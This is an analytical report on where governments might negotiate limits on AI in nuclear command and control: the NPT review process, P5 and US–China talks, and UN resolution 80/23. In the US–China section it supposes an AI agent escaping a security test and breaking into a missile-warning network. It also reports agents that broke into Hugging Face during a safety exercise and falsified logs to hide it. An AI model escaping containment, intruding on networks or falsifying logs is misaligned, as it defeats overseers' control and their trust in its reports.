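If Kazakhstan wanted the five nuclear-weapon States to explain how they use AI in missile warning, it would probably begin with a working paper at a Preparatory Committee session. The committee would have little time to discuss it. Its final report, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Materials related to the 2026 NPT Review Conference* (2026), records 29 meetings on substance across the three sessions of 2023, 2024 and 2025. The committee divided that time equally among six blocks of subjects, so each block got about five meetings in three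 years. AI in missile warning would share its block with the rest of the disarmament agenda.

The chair might then mention Kazakhstan's idea in a summary of the session, but states can dispute even a summary. In 2023 Russia and Iran objected to the chair's summary, and it did not appear in the official record even as a working paper, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Editorial Preface* (2026). The 2024 summary was listed as a working paper, though Reaching Critical Will's *NPT News in Review* (2026) reports that Russia insisted on a footnote saying it was not a consensus document. The chair had already written in the first paragraph of the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Chair's summary* (2024) that the text was "not agreed language".

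At the Review Conference, the three Main Committees would have to divide AI issues among themselves. Command and control would go to Main Committee I, safeguards to Main Committee II and power stations to Main Committee III. Software that searches satellite images could fall under two of them.

Under the rules, any Main Committee can set up a subsidiary body for "focused consideration of specific issues", and AI would qualify. Subsidiary bodies meet in private, normally without sound recordings, which might encourage franker discussion than a public session. But every party can normally attend, so the problem of secrecy would remain.

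The parties seek consensus on the final document out of habit more than legal requirement. Under the draft rules for 2026, if efforts to reach consensus fail, the president defers the vote for 48 hours and keeps looking for agreement. After that, two-thirds of the states voting can adopt a text, provided they include a majority of the states taking part. The parties have not adopted final documents this way, and doing so for AI in command systems seems unlikely to gain them much. An outvoted nuclear-weapon State could ignore the result, and the document would lose its main value, which is that everyone accepted it.

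Although a final document is not a treaty, some passages of one adopted by consensus could affect how the NPT is interpreted, because general treaty law takes account of agreements among all the parties on what a treaty means. Williams notes that states disagree about whether the commitments of 2000 and 2010 are legally binding. Even so, the 14 states of the Stockholm Initiative still invoke the "13 steps" of 2000 and the 64-point action plan of 2010, and a pledge on human control could last as long.

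National reports may be more promising in the short term, because a government can submit one even if the conference collapses. The 14 states want all parties, and the nuclear-weapon States in particular, to report regularly on their efforts to reduce risks from new technologies. The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative wants the nuclear-weapon States to report at least twice in each review cycle and take questions about their reports. In 2023 the chair of a working group on the review process suggested that governments submit reports three months before the meeting and receive questions a month before it. The chair's suggested template includes measures against accidental or unauthorised nuclear use, so a government could describe its safeguards on AI under that heading without waiting for agreement on a new one.

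A weakness of reporting is that each government chooses what to reveal. A government could satisfy the template with a sentence promising human control, without disclosing whether an AI model filters its radar data. BASIC's *Transparency and Accountability at the 2026 NPT* (2026) finds renewed interest in reporting and several working papers on it, but continuing confusion about what transparency means.

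### The proposals

Those who want the NPT to take up AI disagree about where to begin, and some would start with AI's benefits because they expect less resistance there. Schiff and Ashtakala (2026) argue in *The NPT can’t ignore emerging technologies anymore* that delegates have focused too much on the dangers. At the 2025 Preparatory Committee, Thailand warned of "catastrophic escalation" from AI in nuclear command and control, and Brazil argued that such uses made nuclear war more likely. Hardly anyone discussed how AI could help inspectors or reactor operators.

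Schiff and Ashtakala, both at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, want the United States, the United Kingdom and France to form an informal coalition with the Vienna Group of Ten, a set of mostly Western countries that prepares joint positions on subjects such as safeguards and peaceful uses. The coalition would have three tasks:

- Present the benefits of new technology alongside the risks in national statements and working papers.
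- Call for a technical dialogue at the Review Conference on what AI means for verification and non-proliferation.
- Work with the IAEA to create an "AI-Nuclear Safety Center", which would offer training, joint research and regulatory support to power-station operators in developing countries.

They have some evidence that the benefits are real. The IAEA already uses machine learning to analyse open-source information and process large datasets, and power companies in South Korea and France use AI in routine plant operations. But they acknowledge many of the IAEA's projects are at an early stage and its work on AI for plant safety is still exploratory. A few of their other examples, such as antineutrino detectors that register changes in a reactor's fuel, are promising for verification but are not AI.

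The political obstacles look greater than the technical ones. The coalition would include neither Russia nor China, and few of the developing countries that the centre is meant to help. States frustrated by the lack of disarmament might also suspect that the nuclear-weapon States were using the benefits of AI to draw attention away from it. The centre does not depend on the NPT, however. Schiff and Ashtakala would place it under the IAEA's Peaceful Uses Initiative, which runs on voluntary contributions, so willing governments could pay for it even if a Review Conference adopted no final document. Endorsement by a Review Conference would mainly help recruit donors and users.

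Alvira (2026), in *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, takes a similar view and expects resistance, even a backlash, if delegates press on to command and control. Alvira hopes that AI for IAEA safeguards could lead to limited cooperation. This use of AI is a sensible place to begin, although safeguards are also political. If a machine-learning model flagged the activity behind a finding of non-compliance, the accused government would want to know who trained the model and on what data.

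Other proposals address command and control directly. In *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, a brief for the European Union that the European Leadership Network republished, Saltini (2025) recommends that the EU get AI onto the NPT's agenda. Saltini argues that governments treat AI as a strategic advantage, which could deepen their reliance on nuclear weapons and so weaken the disarmament pillar. Saltini also thinks states without nuclear weapons should take part because the stakes are so high.

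The brief recommends that the EU write a working paper for the 2025 and 2026 meetings and hold side events. Holding events is much easier. The United States held one on emerging technologies in 2023, and Germany held two in 2024, one of them on AI in nuclear decision-making. In February 2026 UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, held an online briefing on AI and the three pillars, where the speakers included Saltini and an IAEA official (UNIDIR, *The nuclear–AI nexus*, 2026). Such events let delegates learn from specialists without negotiating, and nobody can block them as Russia and Iran blocked the 2023 summary.

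Saltini does not treat the NPT as sufficient. The brief puts the REAIM summits first as a place for European leadership and describes US–Chinese talks as potentially ideal for addressing the risks in command systems. Saltini also calls for research to identify which uses of AI are too dangerous, on the principle that a software failure must never lead to catastrophe, and thinks this research could support an agreement on thresholds among the nuclear-weapon States. The NPT's role would be to keep the other parties involved in the meantime.

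The Stockholm Initiative's paper of April 2025 is the most detailed state proposal. Its sponsors, among them Germany, Japan, Kazakhstan and South Korea, made nine recommendations to the 2026 conference. They asked the nuclear-weapon States to commit to human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, to refrain from interfering with one another's command systems, and to carry out "fail-safe reviews", independent checks on the safety and reliability of their weapons and related systems. They also wanted parties to discuss how AI could help the IAEA.

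The paper is not fully consistent about which decisions humans should control. The sponsors ask for human control over "decisions to use nuclear weapons" in their recommendation. Earlier, they suggest a commitment covering "decisions that could lead to the use of a nuclear weapon", which might include an officer's judgement that an incoming warning is genuine. They also welcome the 2022 American, British and French paper, whose promise is wider still because it covers informing decisions. A negotiator could use the sponsors' paper to support any of the three versions.

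In a King's College London plan, Williams proposes a more permanent arrangement. Some nuclear-weapon States and other parties would form a Science and Technology Working Group within the NPT, with one chair from each side, such as Britain and Mexico or the United States and South Africa. The group would study the risks, look for ways to reduce them and identify useful applications, drawing on experts from industry and the Global South. Willing states could start it without waiting for all 191 parties. But a group without Russia or China would learn little about their command systems, and Williams admits that the NPT's agenda is already full.

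The parties' working papers for the 2026 conference were numbered up to at least 71 in the list kept by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. None of the first 15 had AI in its title, although one, on reducing the risk of nuclear conflict, may have discussed it. The European Union's first four papers were on transparency, the nuclear test ban, fissile material and cancer treatment in southern Africa, so their titles don't show that the EU took Saltini's advice.

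The Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative's 97-paragraph paper of March 2026 does not mention AI by name. The closest reference is one item in a list of 11 possible ways to reduce nuclear risk, on minimising vulnerabilities related to "potentially disruptive new technologies and cyber capacities". That phrase comes from the draft that failed in 2022, which shows that unadopted wording can survive in the NPT review process. Four of the Initiative's 12 members, Canada, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, had backed specific language on AI in 2025. The vaguer text may reflect what the other eight would accept, or the group may simply have drawn mostly on its older papers.

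### The objections

Rand's main worry, that AI could crowd out other nuclear problems or become tied to old disputes, rests partly on experience. Russia has refused arms control talks with the United States, saying it cannot separate them from the war in Ukraine, and Rand thinks something similar could happen with AI. A government that feared a disarming first strike might refuse to discuss its command systems until its rival gave up the missiles that threatened them, and the parties would then make no progress on either subject.

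Vague debate also has risks. Rand argues that diplomats who talk about AI as a revolution in warfare may encourage the arms race they are trying to prevent. Many diplomats have little technical background, and formal NPT meetings leave limited room for technical experts. Rand would prefer a separate expert forum, modelled on the group that discusses autonomous weapons under the CCW, which would pass its findings to the NPT later. It could begin with a narrow topic, such as the use of AI to analyse satellite images for verification and what to do when states dispute the results.

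On linkage, supporters of the NPT can reasonably answer that the treaty is a set of linked promises, and that states without nuclear weapons have little leverage over the five nuclear-weapon states except through those links. Moving AI to a separate forum would protect it from the disarmament dispute, but it would also make it easier for the five to discuss software without addressing their arsenals. The CCW group is not an encouraging model either, since Rand concedes that its members have failed to agree even on a definition of autonomous weapons.

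Rand is more persuasive on overload, at least about a negotiated text on command and control. The parties have about five meetings per block in a whole preparatory cycle, too few to properly cover a subject on which most of them have no expertise. The objection is weaker against a side event, a line in a national report or a technical session on safeguards, because none of these needs agreement among 191 governments. The technical session is also close to what Rand recommends.

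A more basic problem is that India, Israel and Pakistan are outside the treaty and North Korea's status is disputed. No reform of the meetings would solve this. The rules allow states outside the treaty to apply for observer status at a Review Conference. With the conference's approval, India, for example, could attend open meetings of the plenary and the Main Committees and circulate a document on how it keeps people in control of its nuclear weapons, but it could not vote.

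India would also have reasons to stay away. NPT parties regularly call on states outside the treaty to join as non-nuclear-weapon states, and the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative did so again in its 2026 paper. Indian officials would be explaining their nuclear command arrangements to a conference that officially holds that India should not have nuclear weapons. The NPT can probably offer no more on (a) than a standard for the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes.

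Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, seemed to doubt even that much shortly before the 2026 conference. When a reporter asked at a press conference on 24 April whether delegates would discuss military AI and nuclear weapons, she replied that governments were beginning to discuss AI in nuclear command "on different platforms" and would hold further consultations in Geneva. IPS's *‘Significant Stress’ as UN Prepares for Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Conference* (2026) also paraphrases her as saying that the NPT conference may not be the forum for taking the issue further. The United Nations' *Press Conference* (2026) entry confirms the event and includes a 43-minute recording, but no transcript.

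The remark is best read as a forecast of where governments would do the work in 2026. Nakamitsu also told IPS that "obviously humans have to retain oversight" of nuclear command and control. During the conference, a statement from UNODA (2026) listed AI among the technologies that could help or complicate verification and create new routes to escalation, so delegates could raise the subject. The conference closed without a final document, and the treaty's parties agreed on no measures to address AI. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* named AI among the dangers facing them.

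## The case for talks among the nuclear-armed states first

If the NPT can set a standard for only five states, talks could instead begin among the nuclear-armed states, either in the P5 process or in pairs, and bring in other countries later.

The best reason to start with talks among the nuclear-armed states is that only they can say which rules would work. Suppose governments wanted a rule against warning a head of state of an attack on the basis of a machine-learning model's output alone. Each nuclear-armed state would need to know whether its radars could confirm what its satellites detected, how many minutes a second check would take, and what its officers should do if the radar and satellite data conflicted. Mexico or Austria could propose the rule, but only the people who run the systems could answer those questions. Australia voted for resolution 80/23 but still described the nuclear-weapon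 States as ultimately responsible for managing nuclear risks and integral to any future discussions, according to UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), a machine-made record.

Secrecy is also a reason to prefer small meetings, though a weaker one than it first appears. An American official could not describe a flaw in missile-warning software to 190 other NPT parties, but Russia and China, the governments from which Washington most wants to hide that flaw, are both in the P5. In a small meeting, though, the participants can trade information. Each can disclose a little, wait for something of similar value in return, and stop if it doesn't come. Most governments at an NPT conference could not reciprocate because they have no nuclear command systems.

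Small groups can also act quickly. In June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline, and they needed no other government's consent. Work done without the nuclear-armed states may have to be redone. When Russia opposed the UN expert group on disarmament verification in October 2025, its delegate warned that anything the group produced without Russian experts would carry no authority for Moscow, and that any future negotiation involving Russia would start from scratch.

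These states may find it easier to negotiate on AI than on the size of their arsenals. China has rejected three-way disarmament negotiations with the United States and Russia since 2019, citing the gap between its arsenal and theirs, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Face à Trump et Poutine, Xi Jinping réclame la destruction totale* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, and the other two have over 5,000 each. But a promise that an officer will check every missile warning would not require equal arsenals or any limit on China's. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that there may be more room for agreement on issues that involve both AI and nuclear weapons than on other issues in either field. Perry World House has started a project to find measures that Beijing and different political leaders in Washington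 might accept.

### What they objected to in resolution 80/23

None of the nine nuclear-armed states supported resolution 80/23, which passed by 118 votes to nine with 44 abstentions. Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, while China, India and Pakistan abstained. Most of the reasons on record concern the text, which suggests that the nine did not all want a smaller forum.

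Russia came closest to making the case for a smaller forum. Its delegate told the First Committee on 30 October 2025 that separating the nuclear uses of AI from the rest of strategic stability was counterproductive, and that such sensitive discussions should take place "primarily among states possessing nuclear weapons potential". That phrase covers more states than the P5, arguably including India, Pakistan and North Korea.

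The Russian delegate also called the initiative premature. RSIS, an international-affairs school in Singapore, reports in *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (2026) that Russia objected because the nuclear-weapon States had not yet discussed the issue among themselves. In the transcript, however, the delegate argues that governments have no shared definition of AI or of human control, so any commitment would be open to conflicting readings. That objection has some force, since states already word their promises so differently, but it applies as much to talks among five governments as to a resolution. The P5 would be a reasonable place to settle the definitions, since its members published a joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2015.

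France, the United Kingdom and the United States gave a narrower reason the next day. In their *Explanation of vote* (2025), they said the draft did "not sufficiently reflect the potential benefits" of AI. They did not list the benefits, though one might be software that helps officers recognise a false alarm. They also repeated their 2022 commitment to human control.

That objection does not seem serious enough to explain a vote against the text, and a few more lines on benefits might have met it. Australia also wanted the text to say more about AI's opportunities but voted for it. Switzerland, another supporter, thought it could have better shown how AI might reduce the risk of nuclear war. Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection, raised the balance between risks and opportunities and abstained, as UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025) records.

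India gave several of these reasons on 3 November. Its delegate said that AI in nuclear command was a complex subject on which states lacked common concepts, that AI might improve command systems, and that governments should not stigmatise a whole technology. The delegate also gave the assurance about human decisions that India repeated in 2026.

According to RSIS, Pakistan also argued that the resolution left out nuclear risks from AI beyond command and control, and that it overlooked differences in how nuclear-armed states manage their command systems and how much they disclose about them. The first point would support a wider agenda, perhaps including (b), AI in conventional forces. The second is a better argument for talks among a few states, because two governments can adapt a measure to their own systems more easily than the General Assembly can. RSIS reports only that China's reasoning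 resembled that of the other nuclear-weapon States. Israel and North Korea explained their positions on other nuclear drafts on 30 October, but not on this one.

The United States objected to the UN as a forum that autumn when it opposed a different draft resolution, L.46, on military AI in general. Its delegation vowed to reject "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI". In its *Explanation of vote* on L.46, it also welcomed engagement with other countries on military AI outside the UN. The United States may have had the same objection to the nuclear draft, L.56, but the reason it gave with Britain and France was that the draft left out the benefits.

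### The P5 process

The United Kingdom started the P5 process, the only regular meeting of the five nuclear-weapon States on nuclear matters. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear-Weapon States Consult as Trump Talks Denuclearization* (2026), the participants are usually senior officials, sometimes at deputy-minister level, and sometimes technical experts, but never heads of state.

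The P5 regularly issued joint positions for several years, until 2016, but have agreed on little in public since then, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. Their latest joint statement, the *P5 Statement on Preventing Nuclear War and Avoiding Arms Races*, which the White House published in January 2022, called avoiding war among themselves and reducing strategic risks their "foremost responsibilities". The statement, issued seven weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, did not mention AI.

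The meetings continued after the invasion. Russia chaired meetings in Riyadh and Geneva, China held one in Dubai, and the United Kingdom held two. China made nuclear doctrines the main subject. A Chinese press release in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *P5 Conferences* (2026) calls that discussion candid and useful for avoiding miscalculation. But the European Leadership Network's *P5 perspectives on the 2026 NPT Review Conference* describes the exchanges as largely static, with formal presentations that do little to test how one state might misread another. It also finds that Russia, and to a lesser extent China, resisted new measures to reduce risk, although both had recently been willing to discuss specific tools.

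AI would be a good subject for a more probing version of these exchanges. British and Chinese officials could ask each other whether human control covers only the launch order or also the software that warns of an attack. Neither side would have to reveal where a model runs or what data it uses. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) lists new technologies among the subjects on which the P5 could agree to modest confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps that make rivals less likely to misread each other.

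So far the five have published no joint position on AI. When France announced its plans for the chair in April 2026, its foreign minister listed measures to reduce strategic risks, a moratorium on producing material for bombs, the nuclear test ban treaty and talks on strategic stability. The five could discuss AI in command systems under risk reduction or strategic stability, but the minister did not mention it.

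The group met in New York in the week of 5 October 2026, at the same time as the First Committee. The public knows of the meeting only because diplomats spoke anonymously to the Arms Control Association's magazine. By November none of the five governments had said what they discussed or whether they agreed on anything, so the public does not know whether AI came up.

That same week showed how other disputes can get in the way. The United States accuses China of carrying out a secret nuclear test in June 2020. On 1 May, Washington, London and Paris proposed that the five discuss ways to detect even the smallest tests. CNN reported on 6 October that China had suggested reciprocal visits to nuclear weapons laboratories. A senior American arms control official then repeated the accusation about the 2020 test at a public event in New York, in a presentation that several diplomatic observers called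 confrontational. On 9 October, senior Chinese officials denied that China had made the suggestion about laboratory visits.

In April the British government backed an American proposal for talks on strategic stability among the P5 (UK government, *This treaty has been a truly vital pillar of international peace*). But after 17 years, the P5 process has produced little public evidence that it could settle a new technical question quickly, and speed was supposed to be an advantage of small groups.

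### American and Chinese talks

The United States and China have moved faster in bilateral talks. The Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 affirmed the principle of human control but set out no procedure for applying it. Contacts under President Donald Trump have mostly concerned AI in general. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, Democrats on the Senate Foreign Relations Committee welcomed news that the two countries would discuss keeping the most advanced models away from non-state actors. That could help with (e), since terrorists who wanted a weapon might turn to such a model.

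On 20 September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York and proposed that the two countries alert each other to AI incidents that affect national security. The proposal left out US controls on chip exports, and China did not immediately say whether it accepted, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

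Trump and Xi met at the White House later that week. The United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (the administration's term for advanced AI is "super intelligence") and a channel for communicating about incidents. China's account was vaguer, saying that the two countries could continue their dialogue and that "AI must be kept under human control", without limiting the principle to nuclear weapons. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) classes the dialogue and the channel as confidence-building measures, not arms control, because they limit neither country's AI and include no means of verification or enforcement.

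An alert channel could still matter in a nuclear crisis. Suppose an AI agent built by an American company escaped from a security test and broke into a network that supports Chinese missile warning. Chinese officers might mistake the intrusion for the start of an attack and have only minutes to decide what to do. A prompt message from Washington that the agent had escaped by accident could give them a reason to wait. The escape and break-in are plausible. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide the break-in.

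Paul Triolo, a China technology specialist quoted by VOA, said that before the channel could work, each government would need rules requiring its companies to report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other, and would probably need technical staff to handle the messages. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, added that news of an incident affecting nuclear command should quickly reach both leaders.

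The recipient would also have to believe the message, since a government that had ordered an attack could call it an accident. Beijing might therefore ask for the agent's logs, and Washington might refuse because the logs would reveal how the model worked. Triolo expected the channel's durability to depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

Neither country would learn through the channel how the other uses AI in its own command systems. Sisson and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai came closer to this subject in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, published shortly before the September summit. Sisson proposed that only humans should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems. Jiang wanted red lines to stop AI from deciding on nuclear use or attacking those systems by itself, a military hotline for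 AI incidents, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries would not use the term for different degrees of machine autonomy. Both researchers took part in an unofficial dialogue that helps inform government talks, but neither government has endorsed their proposals, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

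The official talks have made limited progress since September. The White House said that the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). In remarks published on 11 November, Bessent described the dialogue as established and the incident channel as still being set up. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command" (Sputnik, 2026, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*). By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that the dialogue had met.

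Bessent and He are economic officials with no authority over the people who run their countries' missile-warning systems. Their dialogue may be a good place to discuss runaway software and model testing, but it would need to involve the armed forces to change how either country uses AI in nuclear command.

Russia joined the two at leaders' level on 19 November, when Trump, Xi and President Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen for their first three-way summit. They promised dialogues on minimising nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons. Xi also proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way for the three to communicate in a crisis, according to Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit With Nuclear Arms Control*. The reported points of their joint statement did not include AI, and the statement set no dates or mechanism for the nuclear dialogue, according to Rotativo's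 *Una guerra nuclear no puede ganarse, firman China, EU y Rusia* (2026). UA.News' *US, China and Russia announce lower nuclear risks* noted that a separate meeting between Trump and Xi that day produced no publicly reported agreement on technological competition.

### Absent states, rivalry and trust

A P5 agreement on AI would omit India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, and an agreement between only the US and China would also leave out Russia. Separate talks could fill some of the gaps. India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every January since 1992, under an agreement not to attack them, and they could conceivably add a notice about AI incidents. North Korea would be much harder to include. Russia's idea of talks among all states with nuclear weapons would in principle include all nine, but a country or organization would have to be willing to invite them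 all.

The five are also deeply at odds. In the same statement that explained their votes on AI, France, the United Kingdom and the United States complained of one nuclear-weapon State's opaque build-up and another's dangerous nuclear rhetoric, clearly meaning China and Russia. In May 2026 China and Russia jointly warned about Golden Dome, the planned American missile defence system, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and Russia warn US Golden Dome poses clear threat*. This rivalry doesn't defeat the case for talks, since a hotline is most useful to governments that distrust each other. But it makes a detailed exchange about missile-warning software unlikely, because each side would wonder whether the other wanted to prevent accidents or find weaknesses.

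States outside these talks could do little to check the results. Satellites can count missile silos but cannot detect whether a model filters the radar data in a command centre. The participants would have the same difficulty, but they have large intelligence services and can question each other. Other governments would have to rely on whatever the participants chose to publish, and the P5 published nothing after their October meeting.

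Some of those governments have asked for more. Zimbabwe said after the First Committee's vote that nuclear-weapon States should account for their conduct to the entire international community through the NPT's review conferences. Egypt regretted that the nuclear-weapon States had not supported the draft even after Mexico, its author, weakened it to seek agreement. The Shenzhen summit also unnerved smaller countries, which feared that the three leaders wanted to divide the world into spheres of influence, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026).

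The P5 could answer part of this criticism without revealing secrets. For example, it could publish an agreed definition of human control and take questions about it at NPT meetings. Other governments still could not inspect the software, but they could compare each state's doctrine and public statements with the definition.

The case for starting with talks among a few states also depends on whether the states that prefer them hold them. The United States told the UN that it would discuss military AI elsewhere, and has since agreed to a dialogue with China, though not one devoted to military uses. Russia argued that nuclear-armed states should discuss AI in nuclear command mainly among themselves, but there is no public sign that it has since proposed such talks.

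## The case for the General Assembly and the nuclear ban treaty

Governments without nuclear weapons cannot make the nuclear-armed states talk to one another, but they can take up the subject themselves in the UN General Assembly. All nine nuclear-armed states are UN members, so the Assembly has none of the NPT's gaps in membership. Each of the 193 members has one vote, and none has a veto. The Assembly adopted Mexico's draft on AI in nuclear command, dated 16 October 2025, as resolution 80/23 on 1 December, less than seven weeks later. Any NPT party that voted against it could have blocked it at an NPT conference.

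Supporters also argue that every country has a stake. If a false alarm at a Russian or American warning centre started a nuclear war, fallout and damage to harvests would affect countries that had no part in the decision. The preamble to resolution 80/23 recalls a document that the Assembly adopted by consensus in 1978, which says that all states should consider proposals to prevent nuclear war. Russia's view that such talks belong mainly among nuclear-armed states is hard to reconcile with that document, which the Soviet Union accepted.

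A country with a stake has a good claim to be heard, but only the states that run nuclear command systems know enough to write detailed rules for them. The Assembly is therefore better placed to set a general standard than to design the procedures for meeting it.

### The four paragraphs of resolution 80/23

In paragraph 1 of its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), the UN General Assembly "demands" human control and oversight of the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, whether or not those systems use AI. The wording is strong but creates no legal duty. The demand applies "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons", which partly answers the worry that a rule about human control would make nuclear weapons seem acceptable. Zimbabwe (2025) said in its explanation of vote that it supported the text "not as a license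 for any use or threat of use".

Paragraph 1 does not define control. Suppose a model's output indicates an attack and an officer has 30 seconds to confirm it, with no other data. Governments could disagree about whether that is human control or a formality. The preamble lists relevant dangers, including shorter response times, hacking and "hallucinations" (false outputs that appear factual), but it gives no test for when control is good enough.

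The preamble also takes note of two pledges. China and the United States made one in 2024 on the decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy of France and the United Kingdom is wider because it also covers actions that inform such a decision. The Assembly urged other states to make declarations like the Chinese–American one, but a state that promised only that much would fall short of paragraph 1.

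In paragraph 2, the Assembly urges nuclear-weapon States to publish policies "explicitly affirming and operationalizing" human control, and to rule out AI systems that start a decision on nuclear use by themselves. A government could affirm the principle in a sentence, but to operationalise it, the government would have to describe a procedure, such as requiring an officer to compare the model's output with the raw sensor data before any warning reaches the prime minister.

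Two features weaken paragraph 2. Governments can choose whether to inform other forums of their measures, and do so "without prejudice to national security", so each can decide how much to reveal. The paragraph also addresses "nuclear-weapon States", a term the resolution does not define. In the NPT it means only five countries, so India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan could argue that paragraph 2 does not apply to them. Paragraph 1 names no particular states and so covers all nine nuclear-armed countries.

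Paragraph 3, which matters most for the choice of forum, stresses the "urgent need" to develop common understandings and confidence-building measures on human control. The Assembly assigns this work to the UN's disarmament bodies, meetings of parties to relevant treaties, and other multilateral and regional forums, within their "respective mandates". Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4* argued before the vote that all states had a role in carrying out this request.

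The wording spared Mexico an argument over which body should lead. NPT parties could discuss the five nuclear-weapon States under paragraph 3, the Conference on Disarmament could discuss all nine nuclear-armed States, and a regional security meeting in Asia could discuss warning times between neighbours. But the wording gives no forum new powers. A government that wants to avoid the subject can still say in any forum that it falls outside that forum's mandate. The Assembly also set no deadline and asked no forum to report back.

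In paragraph 4 of the resolution, the Assembly put the subject on the provisional agenda of its next session, which began in September 2026. The resolution guarantees no other follow-up. The wider resolution on military AI that the Assembly adopted the same day went further and convened a meeting in Geneva.

### Who voted for what

The First Committee approved the draft by 115 votes to eight, with 44 abstentions, about a month before the full Assembly adopted it. The official record, the UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025), dates the committee vote to 31 October, at the 22nd meeting. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, gives 6 November. The October date must be right, because several delegations explained their votes on 3 November.

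France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States also asked for votes on the draft, and delegates voted separately on two of its paragraphs. The results below, from Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Text | First Committee | General Assembly |
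|---|---|---|
| Sixth paragraph of the preamble, on the technical limits of AI | 94–8–47 | 104–7–47 |
| Paragraph 4, on discussing the subject again in 2026 | 101–7–43 | 104–8–44 |
| Resolution as a whole | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 |

Paragraph 4 keeps the subject on the Assembly's agenda and sets no standard for anyone to meet, so the vote on it is the best evidence of what governments thought of the Assembly as a forum. In the committee, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States voted against the paragraph, while China, India, North Korea and Pakistan abstained. The three Western powers complained that the draft undersold AI's benefits, but that does not explain why they voted against another discussion, where they could have raised those benefits.

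Three American allies, Belgium, Canada and Japan, abstained on the resolution as a whole but voted for the paragraph on returning to the subject in 2026. Pakistan voted for the preamble's paragraph on the technical limits of AI, and was the only nuclear-armed state to support either paragraph that was put to a separate vote.

Military alliances seem to account for most of the abstentions. All 29 NATO members without nuclear weapons of their own abstained in the committee, as did Japan and South Korea, which also rely on American nuclear protection. Australia relies on it too but voted in favour. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think-tank Observer Research Foundation, suggests that the vote shows how countries close to nuclear-armed states see the danger. Those countries' votes were mixed. Kazakhstan, which borders Russia and China, was a sponsor, and Bangladesh and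 Nepal voted in favour, but Mongolia, which also borders both, abstained.

Campaigners were alarmed that so many allies did not support the resolution. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, called it an important step but saw "grave danger" in the opposition and abstentions. A comparison with the vote on the nuclear ban treaty is more encouraging for the sponsors. On the same day in December, the Assembly adopted its yearly resolution supporting the treaty by 119 votes to 45, with 12 abstentions. The AI resolution had almost the same number of supporters but 36 fewer opponents. Japan, for instance, voted against the ban treaty resolution and abstained on the AI one.

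### What supporters and Japan found wanting

Some governments that voted for the resolution thought it too weak. According to UN Transcripts, Egypt regretted how much Mexico had conceded and saw risks from AI across the life cycle of nuclear weapons, not only in command systems. That life cycle would include a model that helped engineers judge whether an ageing warhead was still safe, which the resolution does not cover. Egypt asked for an urgent discussion based on scientific evidence "before it is too late".

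Switzerland's complaints were more technical. Its delegate said that the text neglected the specific features of human control of nuclear weapons and lacked a concrete plan for follow-up. Switzerland abstained on the preamble's paragraph about technical limits because it seemed to mix the general risks of digital systems, such as hacking, with those particular to AI. The delegate also thought the wording might overstate the danger by implying that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

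The Swiss criticism of the follow-up matters most for the choice of forum, and the text supports it. Paragraph 3 lists several kinds of forum but does not specify what any of them should produce. The Assembly could have asked the secretary-general to collect national policies in a report, which would at least have shown which governments had published a policy.

Japan had abstained because of the balance between risks and opportunities, but it praised Mexico's willingness to revise the draft and offered to continue the dialogue. In the same statement, Japan said it voted against the ban treaty resolution because changing reality requires engagement with the nuclear-weapon States. A second resolution that said more about how AI could catch false alarms might win Japan's support. France, the United Kingdom and the United States would have less reason to change position, given their votes on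 paragraph 4.

### The 2026 session

RSIS describes resolution 80/23 as having created a key platform for continuing dialogue, which is generous for a single agenda item. The item lets governments speak on the subject, but for the Assembly to do anything more, one of them has to draft a new resolution.

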